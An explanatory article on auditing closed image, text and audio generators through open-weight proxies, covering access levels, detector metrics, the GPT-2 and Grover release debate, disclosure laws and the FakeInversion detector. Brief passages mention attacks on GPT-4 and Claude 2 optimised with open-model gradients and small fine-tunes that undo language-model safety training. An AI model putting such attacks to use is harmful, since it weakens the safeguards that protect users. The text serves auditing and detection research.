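# Using open-weight generative models as proxies for auditing closed generative systems

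## What closed generators withhold and how an open generator can stand in

Auditing a generative model by proxy means studying a model that anyone can download to learn about one whose maker keeps it private. People who build detectors of machine-made images, music, video or text do this routinely, as do some who look for bias or copied training data. They often have little choice, because outsiders can use many of the best-known generators only through a website or a programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another.

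### Weights, decoders and the word "closed"

A generative model is a program that produces new material resembling the examples on which its developers trained it. Its weights, a list of often billions of numbers, determine its behaviour. Training adjusts them until the outputs come close to the examples. Anyone who has the weights and the code to run them has the model. A text generator uses its weights to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), picks a token, and repeats. Many image, video and music generators work in two stages. They first produce a compressed representation, a comparatively small grid of numbers, which a decoder then expands into pixels or sound. The decoder fills in fine detail that the grid lacks, and in doing so leaves faint statistical regularities in the output. Researchers call these regularities artifacts, and many detectors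 depend on them.

*Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu et al., 2026) calls a language model open-weight if its architecture is transparent and its weights are accessible, and closed-weight if outsiders have no access to its internal states. The GPT-6 and Claude families are closed, while Llama, Qwen and Mistral are open-weight. The distinction applies equally well to other media. Among image generators, OpenAI's gpt-image-2.6 and Midjourney are closed, while Stable Diffusion and FLUX.1-dev are open-weight. Google's Veo is a closed video generator, while Alibaba's Wan 2.1 and Tencent's HunyuanVideo have downloadable weights. In music, Suno and Udio are closed services, and open models include Meta's MusicGen.

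Commercial generators can have open weights. Black Forest Labs, for example, sells commercial licences for FLUX.1-dev, but anyone can download the weights. A detector's good score on a set of "commercial generators" is therefore evidence about closed generators only to the extent that the set includes them.

### What each kind of access allows

The usual terms for levels of access come from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines black-box access as the ability to design inputs, submit them and analyse the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's inner workings, and white-box access gives an outsider full access to the model. The paper adds its own category, "outside-the-box" access, for information about how the developer built and deployed the system.

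| Access | What the outsider gets | What a detector builder or auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for chosen inputs | Collect samples within the service's limits; run test sets; try attacks written by hand or developed on another model |
| Grey-box | Some internal quantities, such as token probabilities | Measure how predictable a text is to the model; use probabilities to guide attacks |
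| White-box | Weights, activations, gradients, fine-tuning | Sample without limit from a fixed version; isolate components such as the decoder; search systematically for failures; retrain |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documentation, internal test results | Trace a flaw to the data or to a design decision; choose tests that complement the developer's own |

For someone building a detector, the clearest benefit of white-box access is that the model file stays the same. A researcher can draw a million samples this year and a million more next year with the same settings, and a critic can repeat the experiment. White-box access also provides token probabilities, which some closed services disclose only in part or not at all. With these, the researcher can run a suspect passage through the model and measure how probable each word is under the model.

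A gradient specifies how small changes in the input or the weights would alter some measured quantity. With gradients, an auditor can steer an input towards a failure instead of guessing, and a detector builder can search for the internal representation from which a generator would have produced a given picture. Casper and colleagues note that many black-box attacks use large numbers of queries to estimate gradients that white-box access would provide exactly.

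Activations are the intermediate numbers a model computes between input and output. Casper and colleagues illustrate their value with sycophancy, the tendency of a chatbot to pander to its user. With only black-box access, an auditor can collect conversations and look for pandering. Access to activations also lets the auditor check whether the user's political leaning can be recovered from the model's internal state. If it cannot, the model is unlikely to be adjusting its answers to that leaning. Fine-tuning, or further training on a small set of new examples, exposes abilities that do not appear in a model's ordinary outputs. Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a language model's safety training.

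Black-box access also makes it hard for an auditor to separate the model's behavior from the effects of the software around it. This software may rewrite the user's prompt or block certain outputs, and Hohensinner and colleagues treat both functions as a grey zone between the inside and the outside of the system. If a closed image service refuses to draw a politician, the auditor cannot tell whether the model is incapable of it or a filter intervened.

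Casper and colleagues base their case on a survey of techniques. They do not compare what two teams of auditors with different access find in the same system, and they concede that some black-box attacks are competitive, particularly against language models. Still, their basic point is hard to dispute, since a technique that needs gradients cannot run without them. They propose that developers give auditors access under safeguards, for instance through an interface that runs the auditor's code on the model without releasing the weights, or in a secure room on the developer's premises. This requires a developer that is willing or legally compelled to grant access. Auditors without such access have only the public interface.

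### Working through an interface

Cost is the least serious difficulty with closed generators. The product page for OpenAI's *GPT Image 1*, an image model since withdrawn, listed a price of $0.042 for a medium-quality square image, and at launch OpenAI priced a high-quality one at roughly $0.19. At those prices, a training set of 100,000 images would have cost $4,200 at medium quality or about $19,000 at high quality. OpenAI charges $30 per million tokens of image output for its current image models, compared with $40 for the older model. A university laboratory can afford such sums once but may struggle to pay them again for every new version of every service. With an open-weight generator, it pays only for computing time.

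The terms of service are a more awkward obstacle. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply to individual users of ChatGPT and its sister products, ban attempts to "automatically or programmatically extract data or Output". That rules out using a script to collect images from the website, and OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* contain the same restriction. Researchers who want samples in bulk must use the API, which is covered by a separate agreement for businesses and developers. The May 2025 version of that agreement forbids customers to circumvent rate limits, which cap how much they can request in a given time, or to bypass "protective measures or safety mitigations". It also forbids reverse engineering, which it defines to include "model extraction or stealing attacks".

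The terms on using outputs matter most to anyone training a detector. Under the agreement, customers may not use outputs to develop AI models that compete with OpenAI's products. There is an exception for models "primarily intended to categorize, classify, or organize data", which fits a detector well, but it applies only if the models "are not distributed or made commercially available to third parties". A laboratory that trains a detector on gpt-image outputs and keeps it in-house is therefore covered. If it publishes the detector, as is customary in academia, the exception no longer applies, and whether it has complied depends on whether the detector competes with OpenAI's products. That is unclear under the agreement, so a cautious university lawyer might well advise against publication.

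Filters bias the sample as well as limiting it. Any training set collected through a service will lack the images its filters block, and those may be the kind that a detector's users care about. Researchers who bypass the filters to collect these images breach the service's terms.

Auditors of a closed generator may also not know which model they are sampling. OpenAI sells some models as dated snapshots, but it also offers undated names such as "chatgpt-image-latest". Its services agreement requires it to notify customers only of updates that materially reduce functionality, so other changes can arrive unannounced. Even dated snapshots are short-lived. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, a running record of retirements, lists shutdown dates in 2026 of May 12 for DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3, October 23 for gpt-image-1, and September 24 for the video model Sora 2, which has no recommended replacement. In the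 summer of 2026, the same record recommended gpt-image-2 as the replacement for gpt-image-1.5. By November, OpenAI had scheduled gpt-image-2 itself for shutdown on February 10, 2027, less than ten months after its snapshot date. The company promises at least three months' notice for image models, barring safety or compliance concerns, and may sell some developers dedicated capacity after a shutdown. For everyone else, a detector study that takes a year from sampling to publication can end up describing a generator they cannot query.

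### How researchers use models they can and cannot download

These obstacles are visible in published research. *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sorted several hundred papers by what researchers did to a language model. Miller and colleagues chose eight open-weight families, from GPT-2 to Llama-3, and for each took up to 100 of the most cited papers that named the family in the title or abstract. Of 557 papers, they kept the 258 whose methods required the weights. For comparison, they examined about 200 papers that mentioned closed models and found 137 that used them. Of these, 129 involved GPT-4 or Claude 3, and the other eight came from a search specifically for papers that fine-tuned OpenAI's older models through the API.

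The resulting taxonomy has eight uses, and a paper could count under more than one. Fine-tuning was the most common in the open-model sample, appearing in 67% of papers. Compression (making a model smaller or cheaper to run) and examination of a model's internals each appeared in 27%, and miscellaneous modifications in 16%. Continued pretraining (further large-scale training on general data) and combining several models each appeared in about 8%, and testing computing hardware in 1%. The eighth use is prompting, which covers any study of inputs and outputs. Miller and colleagues conclude that five of the eight uses are impossible without the weights and that two more, fine-tuning and examination, mostly depend on them. All 129 of the GPT-4 and Claude 3 papers relied on prompting.

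Miller and colleagues discarded papers that merely prompted an open model, so their percentages describe research that needs weights, not research on open models in general. This selection partly explains why open models turn up in more varied uses. The closed-model sample is more informative because no comparable filter applied there, and the search still found almost nothing but prompting. The study covers only text models, in papers from 2019 to 2024, and classifies what researchers did to a model without regard to why. It therefore doesn't show how many of the 258 papers studied an open model in order to say something about a closed one.

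The gap has since widened in at least one respect. Miller and colleagues counted fine-tuning as partly available on closed models, using OpenAI's API as their benchmark. They noted that OpenAI had changed its fine-tuning service twice during their project, most recently by cutting the data limit from 1 GB to 512 MB. In May 2026 OpenAI closed the service to organisations that had never used it, and from January 6, 2027 existing customers will also be unable to start new jobs.

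None of the eight open families they sampled came with its pretraining data, so downloadable weights do not guarantee outside-the-box access. Most of the open models in the sample had between 7 and 70 billion weights, fewer than state-of-the-art closed models often have. The available proxy is often smaller than the closed system an auditor wants to study, and may be unrelated to it.

### Three jobs for a proxy

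Security researchers were early to use open models as stand-ins for closed ones. Casper and colleagues report that researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using an open model's gradients to optimise an attack, then trying it on the closed model. They also describe a cooperative version, in which a developer gives auditors a mock model to work on freely and later runs the finished tests on the real system. In both cases, the conclusions come from testing the real system.

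Detector builders most often use an open-weight generator as a source of training data. They generate as many fakes as they need, train a detector on them, and apply it to the output of closed services. Researchers can also use an open model as a surrogate scorer. They give it a suspect item and measure how predictable the text is to the model, or how faithfully the model can reconstruct the image, in the hope that material from a closed generator will stand out on the same measure. Finally, auditors can test the open model itself, measuring its biases or how much of its training data it has memorised, and take the result as an indication of how a closed model behaves.

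All of these uses rest on one pattern of inference:

1. The proxy has property P.
2. The closed system resembles the proxy in whatever causes P.
3. Therefore the closed system has P.

The proxy can establish only the first step of the inference. When the proxy supplies training data, P is the presence of certain artifacts, probably caused by the decoder's design, so the inference holds if the closed service uses a similar decoder. When it serves as a surrogate scorer of text, P is a tendency to assign high probability to certain word sequences. The cause is presumably the training data and training method, which large language models share to some unknown extent. When it serves as a test subject, P might be a stereotype, with causes anywhere from the web pages in the training set to the instructions given to human raters.

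The second step is hard to justify because closed developers withhold the facts that would support it. A researcher may know from a technical report or a leak that two models share a lineage (a common base model, component or dataset), but more often the resemblance is a guess. How easily the researcher can check that guess depends on the task. Checking a detector's verdict on a closed service requires only some outputs from that service, which black-box access provides. Claims about a closed model's internals can't be checked this way, which is one reason some critics hold that evidence about a system can come only from the system itself.

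### Measuring whether a detector works

A detector scores each item and labels it as generated if the score exceeds a chosen threshold. Suppose a detector trained on an open generator gives four real photographs the scores 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.60, and four images from that generator the scores 0.40, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90. With a threshold of 0.5, it catches three of the four generated images and wrongly flags one photograph. Its accuracy, the share of all items it classifies correctly, is 6/8, or 75%. Its false positive rate, the share of real items it flags, is 1/4, or 25%.

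Two other measures depend only on the ranking, not on the threshold. The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a random generated item scores higher than a random real one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the example, the generated image scores higher in 15 of the 16 pairs, so the AUC is 15/16, or 0.94. To compute average precision, one goes down the list from the highest score, records the share of items so far that are generated each time a generated item appears, and averages those shares, which gives (1 + 1 + 1 + 4/5)/4 = 0.95. Random scores would give an average precision near the proportion of generated items in the test set, so average precision is not comparable between sets with different proportions.

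Now let the same detector meet a closed generator whose four images score 0.32, 0.38, 0.42 and 0.48, with the photographs as before.

| Test | Fakes caught | False positive rate | Accuracy | AUC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open generator, threshold 0.5 | 75% | 25% | 75% | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Closed generator, threshold 0.5 | 0% | 25% | 37.5% | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Closed generator, threshold 0.31 | 100% | 25% | 87.5% | 0.75 | 0.68 |

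At the old threshold, the detector misses every fake and performs worse than chance. Its ranking is still informative, and a lower threshold would improve accuracy, but someone without samples from the closed generator couldn't know where to set it. A paper that reports only AUC can make a detector look more ready for use than it is, and one that reports only accuracy at a fixed threshold can hide a useful signal.

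### Why the test must use closed generators

Further testing on the proxy would not have revealed the drop in the second row. Tests on other open-weight generators are better, but they measure how much open generators resemble one another, and many of those descend from the same few base models. The second step of the inference concerns the closed system, and the direct check for a detector is to run it on outputs from closed generators that were not used to develop it. These outputs must be kept out of training, threshold selection and the choice between rival versions of the detector. Otherwise, the score no longer shows how well the detector would work on a service that was not used in its development.

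Such a test is far cheaper than training on closed outputs. A thousand high-quality images at the launch price of gpt-image-1 would have cost about $190, and that is enough to estimate a detection rate of 90% to within about two percentage points. The contractual problem is also smaller, because no model is trained on the outputs. However, the result applies only to the version that the researcher sampled, and once the provider retires or changes that version, nobody can sample from it again.

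## Grover, GPT-2 and the choice between releasing weights and releasing less

What a developer releases determines whether outsiders need a proxy. In 2019 two groups made that choice publicly for text generators of the same design, and drew partly different lessons about what people need to build detectors. OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 in February and held back its larger versions for fear of misuse. In May, researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI presented Grover, a generator of news articles. They argued that strong generators should be public, because Grover itself was the best detector of the text it generated.

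### Grover as generator and detector

For *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) built Grover, a news-writing model, to study what a propagandist could do with one. They used GPT-2's architecture, built versions with 124 million, 355 million and 1.5 billion weights, and trained them on 120 gigabytes of news. A user can supply a headline, date, author or outlet and have Grover write the rest. When the largest version rewrote articles from propaganda sites, paid raters scored the results 2.42 out of 3 for trustworthiness, compared with 2.19 for the human-written originals.

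To turn Grover into a detector, the team added a layer that labels an article as human-written or machine-written and trained it on 5,000 articles of each kind. They started the detector from a copy of the weights saved shortly before the end of Grover's training, so that the detector and generator would be similar but not identical. They compared it mainly with detectors based on GPT-2 and BERT, a Google model that reads text in both directions at once. The team gave BERT extra training on news. All the detectors then classified articles one at a time, half of them written by the largest Grover.

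| Detector size | Grover | GPT-2 | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 120 million weights | 71.3% | 67.7% | 67.2% |
| About 350 million weights | 79.5% | 70.1% | 68.0% |
| 1.5 billion weights | 91.6% | not tested | not tested |

The abstract compares Grover's 92% with 73% for the best rival, although no rival scored above 70.1% in this test. The winning detector also had more than four times as many weights as any competitor. At equal size, Grover led by about nine points in the middle row and four in the top row, so more than half of the advantage reported in the abstract came from size. Grover and GPT-2 share an architecture, so the nine-point gap must come from training. Grover was trained only on news, in the same training run as the generator. Extra training on news did not help BERT catch up, which suggests that Grover's close relation to the generator mattered, but BERT differs from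 Grover in too many other ways to be sure.

Zellers and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for why a detector would benefit from being similar to the generator. A model that samples from all possible tokens occasionally picks a very unlikely one, and its text drifts further from human writing as it gets longer. Grover avoids this with nucleus sampling, which considers only the most probable tokens at each step, up to a combined probability *p*, and ignores the tail of rarer ones. Human writers do use tokens from the tail. If each human token falls inside the permitted set with probability *p*, a human text of *n* tokens stays inside it with probability *pⁿ*. For *p* = 0.96, that is 1.7% at 100 tokens and roughly one in 700 million at 500. A long article with no tokens from the tail is therefore almost certainly machine-written, but a detector can use this only if it accurately estimates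 where the generator's tail begins, which a near-copy of the generator is well placed to do.

A real defender would seldom have 5,000 articles from an adversary's exact model. The team therefore also trained detectors on a few articles from the largest Grover, supplemented with output from a smaller one. With between 16 and 256 target articles, adding the smaller model's text raised accuracy from around 50%, which is chance, to around 78%. Accuracy rose to about 92% as the share of target articles grew. This was an early test of a proxy under favourable conditions, since the two models shared their architecture and training data. Zellers and colleagues also report that Grover was 96% accurate on news written by GPT-2, which had different training data.

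### OpenAI's staged release

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) describes how OpenAI released GPT-2 in four stages: the version with 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. Until November, almost no one outside the company had access to the largest version.

In May, OpenAI published outputs from all four versions of GPT-2, including the two it was still withholding, so anyone could train a detector for a model they had never run. For each version, the dataset holds 250,000 unrestricted samples and another 250,000 made with top-K sampling, which limits each choice of token to the 40 most probable. It also includes 250,000 human-written web documents for comparison.

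Clark, Radford and Wu published an early detector, a simple statistical classifier based on the words and word pairs in a text. It was right 92.7% of the time on top-K text from the largest model and 74.3% on unrestricted text. They also tried GPT-2 as its own detector, using the probability it assigned to each text. This worked less well, catching 81.8% of top-K samples, and the smallest GPT-2 did as well at it as the largest.

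The comparison is a little unfair to Grover's makers, who had trained their detector for the job. In later OpenAI experiments that were closer to theirs, Solaiman and colleagues trained detectors from GPT-2 and from RoBERTa, a Facebook model with a different architecture and vocabulary. The RoBERTa detectors were consistently more accurate than GPT-2 detectors of the same size, and recognised text from the largest GPT-2 with about 95% accuracy. Solaiman and colleagues note that RoBERTa's advantage partly contradicts the Grover result. One possible reason is that OpenAI could train on hundreds of thousands of generated texts, and a detector with that many examples may gain less from starting as a copy of the generator.

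The same team measured how well a RoBERTa detector transferred between model sizes and sampling methods. Each test set had 5,000 human and 5,000 generated texts, so random guessing would be 50% accurate.

| Detector trained on | 124M, unrestricted | 1.5B, unrestricted | 1.5B, top-K | 1.5B, nucleus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124M, unrestricted | 99.2% | 85.0% | 50.2% | 56.1% |
| 1.5B, top-K | 50.5% | 50.2% | 99.1% | 73.3% |
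| 1.5B, nucleus | 96.7% | 94.4% | 96.4% | 96.0% |

The first detector's score fell by 14 points when the text came from a model twelve times the size of the smallest one, and it did no better than guessing when the sampling method changed. The second detector was trained on the right model's output but still failed completely on that model's unrestricted text. This is a concern for anyone using an open text generator as a proxy, because a closed provider can also change the sampling method without notice. Training on nucleus samples from the largest model solved the problem in every case.

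Text from fine-tuned models was harder to detect. When OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews, the word-counting detector's rate on top-K text fell from 92.7% to 70.2%, though Clark and colleagues attribute about half of the drop to the reviews being shorter. In August OpenAI estimated that a deployed detector would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. At lower accuracy, false positives can outnumber correct detections. If 1,000 of a platform's 100,000 articles are machine-written, a detector that is right 95% of the time on both kinds catches 950 of them but also flags 4,950 human articles, so more than four in five of its flags are wrong. When OpenAI released the full model in November, "to facilitate detection of outputs", it warned that 95% accuracy was too low for the detector to be used alone.

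### The case for releasing weights

Zellers's argument for release in The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover* (2019) starts from the premise that withholding a model doesn't stop a serious adversary. This was sound at the time, because the largest Grover cost only about $35,000 to train, and by August 2019 OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. The premise is weaker for today's leading models, which cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), although a spammer can manage with a much less capable model.

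The case for release also assumes that the released model would do little harm. Zellers thought Grover's articles were too flawed and too hard to steer to be much use to propagandists. OpenAI's monitoring of public forums was consistent with this. It found people discussing misuse of GPT-2 but no sign that they were building anything. Solaiman and colleagues concede that such monitoring would miss misuse by a government. This assumption has to be checked again for each new model.

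The two projects disagree on the third premise, that defenders need the weights to build the best detector. RoBERTa's success suggests that they need plenty of varied output instead, but someone has to generate it. OpenAI's May dataset contained no nucleus samples, which turned out to make the most robust training set. Researchers who had only the dataset had to wait for OpenAI to provide these samples, which they could have generated in an afternoon with the weights.

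The argument also assumes that a detector built from the released model will work on whatever model the adversary uses, a premise Zellers leaves mostly implicit. If serious adversaries train their own models, a detector that excels on Grover's text is useful only to the extent that it transfers. Grover's 96% on GPT-2 news is encouraging. But Solaiman and colleagues report that researchers at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 on extremist writing and found that Grover missed most of the fine-tuned model's output. Grover almost never flagged human text, however, so even a few detections from one network of accounts would be grounds for suspicion. Solaiman and colleagues also cite work at Facebook in which detectors transferred well between models of similar size and training data, and much worse when the data differed.

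### Misuse, and weights that nobody can recall

The obvious objection to release is that it helps the people whom the detector is meant to catch. Solaiman and colleagues told the Grover team that releasing models enables misuse and that "defenses are not impenetrable". The Middlebury researchers had shown that GPT-2 could be tuned to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended withholding the model on the ground that fake media had never been so easy to make. Publishing a detector carries a similar but smaller risk, since an adversary can test drafts against it until one passes.

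Releasing weights is also irreversible. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) points out that weights fit into fairly small files that people can share without trace. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) adds that a developer can't make sure existing copies receive safety updates. So the developer can't take the model back if the detection premise proves wrong.

Defenders of release argue that a release should be judged by its marginal risk, the harm it adds to what people can already do with existing tools. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) develops a framework for assessing this risk. It finds the marginal risk low in some cases, but concludes that there is too little research on several kinds of misuse to judge. The marginal-risk argument is strong for a generator no better than those already available,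 but weak for one far ahead of the open models. An open proxy is least likely to be adequate for that kind of generator, so the case for release is weakest where detector builders would benefit most. It therefore matters how much of that benefit a provider could deliver while keeping its weights.

### What a provider can offer instead

A dataset of outputs is the easiest thing for a provider to release, and GPT-2's release showed that it can support a good detector. The dataset has to cover the relevant sampling settings and kinds of content, and the provider has to update it for every new version of the model. An image or music company could go further and publish its model's decoder but nothing else from the model. Researchers could then pass real pictures or recordings through the decoder to obtain its artifacts, as some have done with open decoders. Anyone hoping to misuse the model would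 still lack the part that turns a prompt into content.

Supervised access gives a few researchers the model itself. OpenAI shared GPT-2 with four institutions, under a non-commercial agreement or through a secure interface for drawing samples, and one of them, the University of Texas at Austin, used it to study how detectors transfer. The Grover team published the weights of its smaller models and sent those of the largest to more than 30 research groups that applied. Neither team found this easy. OpenAI describes extensive negotiations, and Zellers complained in The Gradient that vetting applicants took a lot of time and that his team had made up the rules on its own. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) recommends that a neutral board choose who gets early access, so that auditors don't have to fear losing it after an unflattering finding. Weights can also leak.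 Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before releasing the weights, but *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) records that they leaked after 12 days.

A provider can watermark its outputs by adding a hidden signal to each one and checking for it later, so detection doesn't rely on accidental artifacts. This works only if the provider cooperates and the signal survives compression, editing and deliberate removal. Watermarking suits closed services better than open-weight generators, whose users can often switch it off.

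Finally, a provider can run a detector itself, trained on unlimited samples of its own output. Barrington, Barua and colleagues (2023), in *Single and Multi-Speaker Cloned Voice Detection*, tested one from the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs on 50 real recordings and 50 made with ElevenLabs, all with added noise and compression. The company's classifier got all 100 right, while the researchers' own averaged 95.8%. Detecting all 50 cloned recordings is still compatible with a true detection rate of about 94%, but the result is impressive for degraded audio.

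The same classifier misjudged synthetic speech from Uberduck, a rival service, and from WaveFake, a research collection made with seven other speech synthesisers. Barrington and colleagues don't give a rate for these errors. ElevenLabs had designed the tool to recognise only its own speech, so the errors reflect a limit of the design more than a defect. Barrington and colleagues' own detector was less accurate when it covered more sources. Its equal error rate (the error rate at the threshold where misses and false alarms are equally common) rose from 0.0% when they trained it on ElevenLabs speech alone to 3.6% with all three sources.

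A "no" from ElevenLabs therefore rules out at most one company as the source of a suspicious recording. Asking every company increases the chance of a false positive. If ten detectors each wrongly flag 1% of real recordings, and their errors are independent, nearly 10% of real recordings will be flagged by at least one of them.

### What California and the European Union require

California has made a version of the provider-run tool compulsory. Its AI Transparency Act (SB 942), enacted in 2024, required providers of generators with more than a million monthly users to offer a free "AI detection tool". An amending bill, AB 853 (California Legislature, *California AI Transparency Act*, 2025), postponed the start from January to August 2026. The requirement in that form lasted less than two months, until SB 1000 replaced it with immediate effect on September 30, 2026.

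SB 1000, whose text CalMatters (2026) reproduces, removes the million-user threshold and places the duty on anyone who produces a generative system publicly accessible in California. The provider must offer a free "disclosure verification tool" that lets users assess whether an image, video or audio file came from the provider's system. The tool must accept uploads or links and work through an API. Providers may restrict access to prevent misuse. They may also rely on a qualifying third-party tool, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026).

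The change of name matters because a tool appears to satisfy SB 1000 if it reads the hidden disclosures that the act also requires, even if it cannot identify a file's origin once someone has removed them. Providers must, as far as is technically feasible, embed these disclosures in their images, video and audio, giving the provider's name, the system's version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. The act tries to prevent removal by requiring disclosures that are "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove". It does not require a tool that recognises other companies' output, and neither the tool nor the disclosure has to cover text.

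Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic content, including text, in a machine-readable form, and requires clear labels on deepfakes. These obligations apply from August 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). The code, published on June 10, is voluntary and sets out practical steps for meeting them. Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026) expects it to become an important reference point for showing compliance. The California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026) quotes the chairs of the group that drafted the code's parts on marking and detection, who describe those parts as aligned with California's act.

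### Who could do without a proxy

A journalist who suspects that a clip came from a particular service no longer needs a proxy if the provider complies with the law and the mark has survived, or if the provider has a detector that works as well on its own output as ElevenLabs' did. The same is largely true of a platform that wants to label content from compliant services, since it can query the tools automatically. Neither can use the tools to establish that a file is real, because the file may come from an open-weight model, from a provider that ignores the law, or from a compliant provider whose mark someone has removed.

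For that broader question they need a general detector, and its builder needs samples. If a service regularly published new datasets of its outputs, the builder could train the detector on that service's outputs without a proxy. Researchers admitted to supervised sampling could do the same. Neither California's act nor Article 50 requires providers to offer outside researchers either option. California's disclosures may help indirectly, because marked files found online are labelled with the system and version that made them, and a researcher could collect them as test material without buying any images.

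Marks and detection tools identify a file's origin but don't examine the model, so they are almost no help to an auditor who wants to know whether a closed model has absorbed stereotypes or memorised its training data. The supervised access that Casper and colleagues propose would help far more.

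## Stable Diffusion as the only source: FakeInversion

The proxies used to detect GPT-2 and Grover shared an architecture with their targets, and sometimes training data as well. Someone building a detector for a closed image service usually has to guess at both. In *FakeInversion*, Cazenavette, Sud and colleagues (2024), from MIT and Google, trained a detector with Stable Diffusion v1, an ageing open-weight generator, as the only source of fake images. They tested it on 11 newer open-weight generators and four closed ones: OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3, Midjourney, and Google's Imagen.

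### Running Stable Diffusion backwards

Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model. Its encoder compresses a 512 by 512 pixel image into a latent, a 64 by 64 grid with four numbers at each point, which has 48 times fewer numbers than the image. During training, a network receives latents with random noise added, along with captions, and learns to estimate the noise. To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise and removes the estimated noise in steps until a clean latent remains, which the decoder turns into pixels.

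A deterministic sampling method called DDIM makes it possible to run this process approximately in reverse. Let zₜ be the latent after *t* steps of adding noise, *e* the network's estimate of the noise in it, and aₜ the share of the original signal (measured as variance) that remains. One step backwards is then:

c = (zₜ − √(1 − aₜ) · e) / √aₜ

zₜ₊₁ = √aₜ₊₁ · c + √(1 − aₜ₊₁) · e

The first line estimates the clean latent, and the second adds the noise back at the next, higher level. Repeating these steps produces a noise map from which Stable Diffusion would generate something close to the original picture. The reversal is inexact because each step uses the noise estimate for the current latent, while the generation step it should undo would use the estimate for the noisier latent. *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection* (2026) reduces this error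 by stopping the reversal early, which gives reconstructions closer to the original.

FakeInversion goes all the way to the noise map and treats the errors as information. It processes each suspect image in four steps:

1. A captioning model, BLIP-2, describes the image, and CLIP, a model that relates text to images, turns the description into numbers.
2. Stable Diffusion's encoder compresses the image, and DDIM inversion with the caption produces a noise map.
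3. Stable Diffusion runs forwards from the noise map, with the same caption, to reconstruct the image.
4. The decoder turns the noise map and the reconstruction into pixels, and a classifier receives both along with the original.

The team trained the classifier, a standard convolutional network called ResNet-50, from scratch on 300,000 Stable Diffusion images and 300,000 real web images from the LAION collection. The caption matters because inversion without one can produce a reconstruction that barely resembles the original, as the team shows with examples.

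### Why inversion might work on another company's images

It isn't obvious that Stable Diffusion's noise map should help with a picture from Midjourney. Cazenavette and colleagues argue that the classifier's three inputs let it estimate roughly how probable the image is under Stable Diffusion. To a first approximation, and up to a constant:

log p(z₀) ≈ log p(z_T) − δ · (ẑ₀ − z₀) / ‖δ‖²

Here z₀ is the latent of the image, ẑ₀ its reconstruction, z_T the exact noise map and δ the error in the computed one. The first term measures how typical the noise map is of random noise. The second measures how far a small error in the noise map moves the reconstruction. If the reconstruction moves far, the model spreads its probability thinly around that image, so the image is less likely.

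Models of this type tend to overgeneralise, giving substantial probability to images that are unlikely in the real world. The argument then assumes that other generators, such as Midjourney, overgeneralise in similar ways to Stable Diffusion, so that their typical mistakes are also probable under Stable Diffusion. This assumption is the second step of the proxy inference, and nothing in the mathematics supports it. The formula is also only a rough guide to what the classifier does, since the classifier never receives δ.

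Wang and Kalogeiton give a simpler reason to expect a signal. A diffusion model learns to estimate noise on real images only, so it is likely to respond differently to images made by other methods. Either explanation could stop holding over time. Qi, Ye and colleagues point out in *A Difference-in-Difference Approach to Detecting AI-Generated Images* (2026) that reconstruction errors for real and generated images converge as generators improve, until random variation in the reconstruction hides the difference. They therefore reconstruct the image twice and compare the two errors. In one set of tests this raised average accuracy from 93.0% to 94.6%, but all the generators in those tests were open.

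### Matching real images to the fakes

A detector can score well on a test without recognising any trace of a generator. If the fakes are mostly digital art and the real images are mostly holiday photographs, a detector that recognises digital art will pass, but it will also label human illustrators' work as fake.

To prevent this, Cazenavette and colleagues built a benchmark called SynRIS. For each fake, they used reverse image search to find a real image with a similar subject and style. They accepted only matches from web pages created before January 1, 2021, days before OpenAI announced the first DALL-E, to keep text-to-image output out of the real images. They also resized every image to 256 pixels on its shorter side and saved it in a lossless format.

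FakeInversion tested how matching affects UFD, a leading detector that applies a simple classifier to CLIP's image features. The researchers retrained UFD on the Stable Diffusion data and set its threshold to catch 80% of the fakes. With DALL-E 3 as the generator, UFD wrongly flagged 36% of unmatched LAION images but 79.5% of real images matched to the fakes in subject and style. It flagged the matched real images and the fakes at nearly the same rate, so its apparent skill had come from differences in subject and style.

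For Imagen, the team could check the benchmark against the generator's own training data. UFD wrongly flagged as fake 36% of LAION images, 66% of images from the training data and 72% of the matched images from the search. The matched images were thus a much better stand-in for Imagen's training data than LAION was. Few outsiders could have run this check, because Google holds the training data and Imagen's developers made the fakes through an internal interface.

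Poorly matched real images can also make a detector look worse than it is. FakeInversion's AUC on DALL-E 2 was 0.747 with matched real images but only 0.571 on an older benchmark that paired DALL-E 2 images with photographs from three research collections. Since the fakes came from the same source in both tests, the real images probably explain most of the difference.

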